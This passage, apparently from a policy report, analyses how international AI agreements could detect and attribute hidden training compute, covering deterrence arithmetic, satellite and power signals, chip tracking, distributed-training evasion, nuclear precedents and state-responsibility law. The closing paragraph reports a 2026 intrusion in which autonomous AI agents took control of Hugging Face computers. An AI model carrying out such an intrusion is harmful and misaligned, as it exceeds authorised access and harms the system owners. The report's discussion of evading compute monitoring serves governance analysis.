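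Violators also act on what they believe the odds to be. Suppose the gain is 100, the penalty is 400, the true chance of timely detection is 60%, and the others will respond half the time. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.30, which is above the 0.20 required for deterrence. But a violator who puts the chance of detection at only 30% gets 0.15 and cheats. Intelligence services like to keep their methods secret, but a method that nobody suspects doesn't deter violators, even if it catches them. At Krasnoyarsk, Soviet leaders expected discovery but misjudged American persistence, so their mistake was about r, the chance of a response. Doubt about who carried out a violation lowers r, because governments hesitate to punish a suspect who may be innocent.

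Coe and Vaynman make a different simplifying assumption, that inspectors may miss a violation but never accuse a state that has complied. They note that a few false alarms would change little, but many would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply.

Fear may be a stronger motive than gain. The calculation so far has valued compliance at zero, as though an honest state had nothing to worry about. Suppose instead that it expects to lose F, on average, because its rival may be cheating, and that a secret programme of its own would remove this danger. Cheating then fails to pay only when

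q × r > (G + F) / (G + S)

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 400, adding a fear of 50 raises the required chance from 0.20 to 0.30. With a penalty of 50, it raises the required chance from 0.67 to 1, so no threat of that penalty is enough. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and still cheat because each suspects the other.

Larger penalties do little to deter a state in this position, because it may believe that its survival is at stake. Evidence that its rival is complying does more, because it lowers F directly. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, written after the attacks of September 2001, Antonia Handler Chayes gives verification the tasks of deterring the would-be violator and reassuring the state that complies. Secret intelligence can help a government catch its rival cheating, but it does not reassure the rival that the government itself is complying. To reassure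 each other, both sides have to reveal evidence that the other can check, which means accepting some of the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

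## Finding hidden compute: what can be seen, at what size and how soon

The chance that inspectors find hidden compute depends mostly on how much of it there is. A state could hardly build a site for 100,000 H100-equivalents unnoticed, but 100 of them fit in an ordinary-looking container. The chance also depends on access, because a state with something to hide can turn inspectors away. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or no access to the suspected state, some need its approval, and some need special rules for advanced hardware. The table below shows how much access each of the main sources of evidence needs.

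| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Whose consent it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought chips, and how many are missing | Chip makers and their governments | Gives an owner, not a location |
| Satellite images | Buildings with unusually heavy cooling | Nobody's | Small sites look ordinary |
| Electricity records | Large loads that never vary | The utility's, and in practice its government's | Many other users have steady loads |
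| Signals intelligence | Traffic into and out of a site | Nobody's | Little training traffic leaves the building |
| Defectors | Sites of any size, and their purpose | Nobody's | Few people know of a small project |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | The suspected state's | Staff may lie well |
| Declared chips compared with declared work | Forbidden work on known chips | The suspected state's, in full | Blind to undeclared chips |

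### Chips without a known owner

Only a few companies make AI chips, so their records show roughly how many exist and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Ordinary buyers probably hold most of the missing chips, but the records are not enough to rule out a single secret project.

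Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or some 3 million, to specific buildings. It works from satellite images, building permits and company statements, orders new images where the old ones are not good enough, and concentrates on large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not establish who uses the chips inside. A map of data centres is therefore little help against hidden access, where the violator rents chips through somebody else.

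A major advantage of sales records is that they come from the seller, so a state that imports its chips cannot block this evidence by keeping inspectors out. A state with its own chip factories would have to open them to inspectors to provide comparable evidence.

### Cooling, electricity and the 10-megawatt limit

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the best outward sign of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this sign becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, which are noticeable on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents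 uses air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 uses the kind of packaged air conditioner that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open study, a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

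Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit. A program that finds half of all such small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. The success rate above 10 megawatts doesn't account for false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 false leads to find one hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the study shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't identify the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

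These results also assume that nobody tried to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be hard to hide.

Electricity records offer a separate check, because a data centre's consumption hardly changes at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. A utility will notice such a load at 10 megawatts, but the load could belong to a smelter, a paper mill, a large hospital or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size. At 100 kilowatts, there are millions of candidates in the United States alone. The check also depends on utilities handing over their records, which do not cover sites that generate their own power. The records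 are most useful when combined with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use far more electricity than its neighbours.

### What concealment costs

Hiding a site better at one stage can expose it at another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed site for 100,000 H100-equivalents, and estimates that it would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Once the site was running, satellites could not see it directly and would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the suspected country's territorial waters, and the hum they picked up could equally come from a ship, a wind farm or a pumping station.

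Building a seabed site would be much easier to spot than running one. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which take the same kind of steelwork, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the heavy power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships. Large training runs also break down often. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, roughly one every three hours, and each repair visit to the seabed would give observers another chance to detect the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state that valued secrecy above cost and speed would build on the seabed, and that disguised or underground sites on land are more likely.

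They also warn that if a state laid its cables before monitoring began, or among ordinary commercial work, nobody would have had reason to notice. The same is true on land, which is a reason to monitor construction for some years before an agreement takes effect.

### Intercepted traffic and people who talk

Intercepting communications is of limited use in exposing a secret training run. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but this traffic stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that traffic on the outside connection is modest and irregular, and that a careful operator can eliminate it. Sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions must be placed near the site, so they can confirm existing suspicions but rarely uncover a site no one suspected. They are most useful for underground sites, which are hidden from cameras.

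People can reveal a hidden data centre of any size. Scher and colleagues point out that it would still need researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers. Their draft agreement would add short interview programmes as spot checks, and sting operations against people who trade in unregistered chips. They also expect whistleblowers, because states would probably sign such an agreement only when fear of AI was already widespread, and some people working on a secret project would share that fear.

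The more people know about a hidden project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one report is about 18% with 20 people, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. In practice, colleagues' decisions are not independent, and a government would pick people it trusted and could threaten their families, so the true figures may be much lower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Information from national intelligence services has the further drawback of being hard for third parties to check.

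### Checking declared chips against declared work

Satellites and defectors help inspectors find undeclared chips. In hidden repurposing, inspectors already know where the chips are but need to find out what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one method, compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check samples of it, for instance by rerunning a declared job. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run.

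The amount of computing that inspectors can leave unexplained depends on the agreement. If they cannot account for 1% of the work done by a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s, the missing part equals the output of 100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, those chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 289 days. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the same gap would be harmless, since even the whole cluster would need almost eight years to reach that threshold.

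Operators will not want rivals to read their data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes devices that tap the cables between machines and give inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but it prevents the operator from substituting different data later without being detected. Inspectors then pick fingerprints at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed system that reports only whether the work was permitted. Random checks are likely to catch a long violation because it leaves traces in many records. If a forbidden run leaves traces in 500 records and inspectors check 1% of all records, they have about a 99% chance of checking at least one of those 500.

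Inspectors still have to work out what caused a mismatch. The draft notes that it may come from cheating, faulty evaluation software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Operators who can always blame a malfunction have little reason to fear discovery, but the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a breach. The two sides would therefore have to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch.

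All this requires the operator's full cooperation and equipment that largely does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) still says that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that states could probably circumvent the technical methods until research advances much further.

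### The race between detection and use

Finding a site is of little use if the violator has already finished. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster needs to reach each total, again at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation. MIRI's draft assumes 50%, which would leave inspectors slightly less time.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
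|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A cluster just large enough for satellites to find reliably would take three days to exceed 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI would ban training, and about seven hours to exceed 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit for post-training. If inspectors find violations at the steady rate of 5% a month used earlier, their chance of finding one within w months is 1 − e^(−0.05w), so they have a 0.5% chance of catching the three-day run while it is under way. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban at 10^25 FLOP. The cluster would take 29 days to reach that limit, which raises the chance of catching the run to about 5%.

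Miotti and Aguirre both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. A violator with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach it, so in practice it would have to build a site with closer to 100,000, which is much harder to hide and would still take 289 days. Miotti also caps clusters at about 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the size at which satellite detection starts to work, while Aguirre's cap is ten times higher. But both proposals also require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a 10,000-H100 site could secretly complete a run of that size in only a month.

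With a low threshold, nearly all the warning has to come before anyone switches the chips on. If it takes a year to collect the chips and build the site, the same formula gives inspectors a 45% chance of finding the project in that year, and the three-day run adds less than a third of a percentage point. Inspectors enforcing an agreement like MIRI's therefore have to catch purchases and construction, while under one like Aguirre's they have some chance of catching the training itself.

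As training becomes more efficient, any given threshold provides less warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that each year algorithms become about three times as efficient and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. The algorithmic gains alone would cut the time needed to train a model on 10,000 H100s from 289 days to 96 days a year later and 32 days the year after that. According to the formula, the chance of discovery during the run would fall from 38% to 15% and then to 5%. An agreement must therefore lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same dangerous abilities, which means it will have to cover sites that are harder to see.

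The two trends together cut the power needed for a given result almost fivefold a year. A project that requires 100 megawatts now would need less than 10 in about 18 months. MIRI's draft restricts research to slow this down. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6% under the draft. If energy efficiency also improved by 6% a year, the drop from 100 megawatts to 10 would take about five years. The draft would therefore allow more time for detection if its limits on research hold, but these may be harder to verify than its limits on chips.

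### Training spread over many small sites

The calculation so far assumes that all the chips are in one place, but an evader could also divide them among many small sites, as in MIRI's example of a hidden build-up. The sites could train a model together through distributed training, in which each group of chips works on its own copy of the model and occasionally combines its results with the others. Each site can therefore be small enough to escape both satellite detection and reporting rules.

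Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulation to estimate what this would cost an evader who kept each group below the draft's original reporting threshold and had up to two years. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The cost rises steeply because splitting training across many small, separate groups wastes much of the computation. A model trained this way with 10^26 FLOP would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site under ideal conditions.

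The lower figures deserve more confidence than the higher ones. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 is about twice as large, while one of 10^26 is about 200 times as large. Rahman took most of the efficiency estimates from much smaller experiments and extrapolated them to models up to 300 times larger. The simulation also assumes that the evader has unlimited good training data, which may not be true of any real project. Rahman considers it a robust finding that evaders could cross the existing and proposed thresholds, but describes the exact values beyond 10^26 as very uncertain.

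This result is a problem for MIRI's own threshold, because a small company could afford a violation costing less than $2 million, and governments could not spot it from above. Even if MIRI's added limit on memory doubled that cost, it would not stop a determined buyer.

Of the possible remedies, Rahman rates chip tracking, whistleblower rewards, limits on the memory and speed of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work highest. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic poorly because the traffic is encrypted and not large enough to stand out. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise says a competent adversary might get past internet providers looking for suspicious transfers. It also discusses lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but says this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

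*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the strongest sceptical position. Mueller, a critic, regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. According to the paper, frontier training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The sharp rise in Rahman's costs suggests that the largest runs will remain visible for longer than that argument implies, but it gives no reason to expect the same of runs near 10^24 FLOP.

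### Data centres or chips?

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, between rival states, tracking chips from the factory works better than searching for data centres, which is often the focus in discussions of compute governance.

Their first reason is that a state could probably hide a group of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Twenty such groups would hold 100,000 chips. If splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement would pay the extra. They also argue that chips are closer to what the agreement regulates. More than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who examined every medium-sized data centre would mostly find no AI chips, and would have to ask for access to classified government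 networks. Finally, fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so there are few to watch.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. They treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

Tracking chips from the factory misses the roughly 20 million that have already left it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if every new chip entered a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. But that search would have to cover all existing chips, and they consider it the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop. Satellites are among the few sources on the list that need neither a cooperative government nor a disloyal insider, which matters when a state refuses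 to join.

The dispute is partly about emphasis, since Scher and Thiergart want governments to watch construction as well. Over several years, the case for tracking chips looks stronger, because buildings become less distinctive while chips still have to come from one of a few factories. In the first year or two of an agreement, though, tracking would miss the chips a cheater had set aside beforehand, so governments would depend on searching for sites and on informers. A later section discusses whether chips could report their own location.

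### Would a large secret project be caught?

MIRI believes that an evader is highly unlikely to keep a large distributed project secret, for three reasons. When the agreement starts, governments would locate and start tracking a very large share of existing chips, leaving few to hide. A network large enough for frontier training would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any technician could report it. Inspectors could then use challenge inspections to follow the evidence from one site to the rest.

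The argument is persuasive for the biggest projects, because each of the three methods works better as the number of chips, sites and people grows. Chips also wear out, so a hidden stock shrinks unless somebody replaces them, and each replacement creates a new risk of discovery.

Detection is weaker at smaller scales, because governments could find a very large percentage of 20.2 million chips and still miss many. If they found 99%, about 200,000 would be missing. If those chips were all as fast as H100s and one violator held them all, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. If governments found 99.9%, about 20,000 would be missing, enough for 10^25 FLOP in the same time. In reality, the missing chips would be scattered among many holders, most of them harmless, but a government that planned ahead could hold a large part of them.

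The second ground also fails for small violations. A frontier project would need tens of thousands of sites and many technicians, but Rahman estimates that an evader could exceed 10^24 FLOP with hardware worth $1.6 million. At MIRI's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 50 of them, which would fit in a handful of small rooms and which a few trusted people could look after. Such a run would not produce a frontier model, and DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute. The violation would matter only if MIRI is right to fear training at that scale.

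MIRI's case also assumes that governments want to find violations and will accept intrusive checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* states this assumption and warns that much more capable AI could defeat methods designed for today's conditions. Whistleblowers and inspections are much less effective if the cheater is a government with firm control over its officials.

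### What nuclear inspectors aim for, and what they missed

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on the same problem of detecting a violation before the violator can exploit it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets timeliness goals based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb component. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. Each goal applies to a set quantity of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

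A compute inspectorate could set its goals in the same way. Suppose it wanted at least a month between losing sight of some chips and the completion of a forbidden run. On the assumptions used above, it could lose track of at most about 960 H100s if the ban were set at 10^24 FLOP, about 9,600 at 10^25 and about 960,000 at 10^27. The world stock is 20.2 million chips, so the inspectorate would have to keep track of all but one chip in 21,000 under the strictest of these bans and all but one in 21 under the loosest.

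The IAEA's goals apply to material that a state has declared. Undeclared sites have taken much longer to come to light:

- Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000 or 2001, and an opposition group exposed it in August 2002.
- By Iran's account, work on a second plant, at Fordow, began in 2007. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA of its existence.
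- American officials dated the start of work on a Syrian reactor near Deir ez-Zor to 2001. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it had run.
- North Korea said that it began an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, a complex that satellites had watched for years, in April 2009. Its location became public only after officials showed it to American visitors in November 2010.

These sites stayed unknown to the public for roughly one and a half to six years. Intelligence services may have known about them earlier, as American officials said they had about Fordow, so the sites may have been secret for less time. But these examples leave out any sites that nobody has found.

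Despite the delays, the Iranian and Syrian sites were discovered before they had produced anything usable in a weapon, because nuclear plants take years to build and longer still to yield material. There would be some warning while a secret data centre was being built, but very little afterwards. Suppose one with 10,000 H100s was finished 12 months after the first chips were bought and discovered after 19 months, the length of time the Yongbyon plant went unnoticed. It would have about seven months to train, enough for some 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well past MIRI's and Al Ramiah's limits but far short of 10^27.

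Other parts of arms control had targets that were easier to detect. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the United States and the Soviet Union verified some treaties on ready-to-use weapons mainly with satellites, and about 300 sensor stations now listen for nuclear tests worldwide. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and releases particles that drift across borders, but an AI training run does neither.

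Even with nuclear tests, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers in the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Negotiators choosing between limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP would be making a similar judgement. The lower limit would forbid more of what they may fear, but enforcing it would require accounting for almost every AI chip in the world.

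## Attribution: establishing who is responsible and how sure one must be

Inspectors who find a hidden cluster know somebody has broken the agreement, but they may not know who. The other parties need to find out before they respond, because sanctions against the wrong state hurt an innocent government and let the violator keep what it gained. Investigators first have to establish which machines and people carried out the violation. Lawyers then have to decide which state or company is legally responsible for those people. Finally, a government has to decide whether to accuse that state or company publicly, with evidence others will believe.

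### From the machines to a government

How hard it is to identify a violator depends on how it got its compute. In a hidden build-up, the state whose territory holds the chips is a suspect from the start. In hidden repurposing, investigators can start with the declared operator. Hidden access and hidden takeover are much harder to trace because the chips belong to an innocent company, and the person using them may be on another continent, concealed by a shell company or a stolen password.

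Past computer intrusions show how such investigations go wrong. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes several cases. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action in Iraq, the US Defense Department discovered that someone was taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and the department blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018, according to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea from North Korean internet addresses to throw suspicion on North Korea.

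Victims can also fail to recognize an attack. The Stuxnet worm disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant for more than a year, while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people. A cloud company whose chips ran slowly because an intruder was using them could similarly blame its own engineers.

A government that is sure who the culprit is may still keep quiet, because a public accusation can expose the source of its evidence and lead people to expect a response that the government would rather avoid. A private warning is sometimes enough to stop a violator, but allies are unlikely to join sanctions without seeing evidence of the violation.

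### When a company's act becomes a state's act

The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, adopted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for someone's actions. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as a ministry, an army or a court, counts as the state's own. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity. A state would therefore still be in breach if its defence ministry hid a computing cluster from the head of government.

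A private company's conduct does not normally count as an act of the state. Article 8 makes an exception if the company is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, in a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States had paid and supported against Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", which a state can meet by helping to plan and supervise an armed group's operations as well as paying for them. However, that case concerned an individual's criminal guilt, and in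 2007 the International Court of Justice kept to effective control for states.

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the occupation became an act of the Iranian state because the government decided to maintain it; expressing approval alone would not have been enough.

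Suppose a private cloud firm gathers 5,000 advanced chips through resellers and installs them in an unmarked warehouse. A state bank finances the purchase with a cheap loan, customs officers let mislabelled crates through, and the technology ministry knows about the project and does nothing. The customs officers belong to a state organ, so their conduct counts as an act of the state, even if they took bribes. The loan and the ministry's inaction look more like the American subsidies to the contras. Under the effective-control test, the firm's training run would probably still count as a private act.

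State ownership of the firm would not by itself make the state responsible for the firm's conduct either. The law treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. A message from the ministry telling the firm what to train would probably make the state responsible. A later decision to take over the finished model and run it as a government system might also do so, since it could amount to adoption under Article 11.

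Under these rules, a government benefits from keeping its hints vague. Drafters can avoid this problem by making each state responsible for what happens on its territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, obliges every party to "ensure" that all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. Under that wording, an undeclared cluster above that size puts the state in breach, whoever runs it. Investigators would have to prove the number and location of the chips, which is much easier than proving what a ministry told a firm. The draft also avoids arguments about motive, because it presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

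The disadvantage is that a government fooled by smugglers is also in breach. A hostile state could even plant a cluster in a neighbour's territory to put that neighbour in breach. A sensible agreement would require any state to shut down an undeclared site at once, and reserve heavier penalties for governments that knew about it or chose not to look.

### How much a warning proves

Most of the evidence against a suspected site will be indirect, and its strength depends on how rare covert sites are. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 candidate sites, of which 5 are covert. Their test flags 90% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones. On average it flags 4.5 covert sites and 49.75 innocent ones, so a flagged site has about an 8% chance of being covert (4.5/54.25).

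Further evidence is easiest to combine using odds. Before any test, the odds that a given site is covert are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. A covert site is 18 times as likely as an innocent one to raise a flag (90% divided by 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18. The table also shows a case in which the sources share mistakes. In that case, each new source also flags half of the innocent sites that the earlier sources flagged, so each flag after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.8 (90% divided by 50%).

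| Sources that flag the site | Probability that it is covert, if the sources are independent | Probability if they share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 62% | 14% |
| 3 | 97% | 23% |

Real sources are seldom independent. A cold-storage warehouse needs heavy cooling, which draws steady power, so satellite images and electricity records will both wrongly flag it as a possible data center. Two intelligence agencies may be relying on the same informant without knowing it, and an analyst who has seen one suspicious sign is more likely to see another in a blurred photograph. In the Abu Dhabi case, the timing and the route were both consistent with Iraqi involvement, but neither was evidence of who had sent the commands. A second source is most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the first. For instance, chip sales records complement satellite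 images of cooling equipment because a cold-storage warehouse buys no AI chips.

The result also depends on the starting estimate of how many sites are covert, which nobody can check. If 50 of the 1,000 sites were covert, a site flagged once would have a 49% chance of being one of them. If only one were covert, the chance would be less than 2%. Two governments that distrust each other to different degrees can therefore look at the same photograph and disagree in good faith about what it proves.

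Waiting for more evidence lets some cheaters through. If a government insists on flags from all three independent sources, its chance of catching a covert site falls from 90% to 73%.

How much certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Let B be the benefit of acting against a guilty party and C the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds C/(B + C). Asking a state to explain a suspicious building does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If C is a twentieth of B, a probability of 5% is enough, and a single flag justifies the question. If a mistaken inspection does half as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 33%, which requires two independent flags. A mistaken trade embargo might do three times as much harm as a correct one does good, which would raise the threshold to 75% and require three independent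 flags.

These ratios are only illustrations, and the parties to an agreement would probably dispute them. A government that believes a secret training run could kill everyone will set B so high that slight evidence justifies drastic action, while one that expects the run to yield a modest commercial advantage will want something close to proof. The parties would do better to agree on the standard of proof for each response before they have a suspect.

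### How one suspect shields another

The starting estimate, treated so far as a fixed number, depends on how potential violators behave, and they react to how suspicious each of them looks. Baliga and colleagues built a formal model of this problem, with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and who made it, then decides whom to punish, if anyone. The defender gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one.

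Let p be the probability that a given attacker strikes when it can, and π the probability that its attack would leave the evidence the defender sees. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that attacker i is guilty is

p(i) × π(i) / [sum of p × π over all attackers]

Suppose that states A and B each cheat at 20% of their opportunities, and that the evidence fits both equally well. Each then has a 50% chance of being guilty. If A starts cheating at 60% of its opportunities, the chance that B is guilty falls to 25%, though B's behavior hasn't changed. B can now expect less punishment for cheating, so it cheats more often, which makes A look less guilty. One aggressive state therefore weakens deterrence against all the others.

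Baliga and colleagues show that better detection, though a natural remedy, can backfire. In one of their examples, Iran is the defender and will retaliate only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel wants to attack regardless of the consequences on 80% of its opportunities, and Saudi Arabia on 50%. On the remaining occasions, the threat of retaliation can deter them.

| Attacker | Attack goes unnoticed | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
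|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, evidence that looks Israeli comes from Israel 76% of the time, and evidence that looks Saudi always comes from Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates in both cases, which deters both countries whenever their motive is weak. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. Evidence that looks Saudi now comes from Saudi Arabia only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which lowers the probability that such evidence comes from Israel to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. Iran now deters neither country, even though it detects every Israeli attack.

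Searching for perfect proof can do similar harm. In another of their examples, American investigators learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the snippet proves that North Korea was responsible, but when investigators don't find it, they begin to doubt evidence that would once have convinced them. North Korea then has less to fear from an attack in which the snippet goes unnoticed. In the example, this raises the probability of an attack from 25% to 33%.

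In the model, a defender always gains from reducing false alarms, and from detecting more attacks when it can also identify the newly detected attackers. Fewer false alarms help partly because an attacker is deterred by the difference between its chance of punishment if it attacks and its chance if it doesn't. A state that faces a 60% chance of punishment if it cheats and a 20% chance if it complies is deterred only by the 40-point difference.

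The defender also does better if it can commit to a response in advance, though threatening harsher retaliation in every case is not always best. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three scholars, recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it is not. It also criticises American strategy for considering rivals one by one. If the United States watches only China and Russia, other states grow bolder, and China and Russia can then hide behind a larger number of plausible culprits.

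A compute agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness. If the United States assumed that every undeclared tenant of a data centre in a third country was Chinese, a Russian ministry or a private developer could rent there with little risk. Either would also have a reason to plant evidence pointing to China, since the model predicts that attackers will imitate whoever is already most suspected.

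The backfiring examples prove that better detection can weaken deterrence, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that attackers know how good the defender's methods are. The problem is much smaller for a hidden build-up than for hidden access or takeover, because the location of a hidden building already identifies a responsible state. For rented chips, under the model, requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities may deter more than adding another sensor that only detects suspicious work.

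### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 software agents took control of computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion, detected earlier that week, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from beginning to end. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face had not yet determined which model powered the agents, or whether the attackers used a commercial service or a freely downloadable model.

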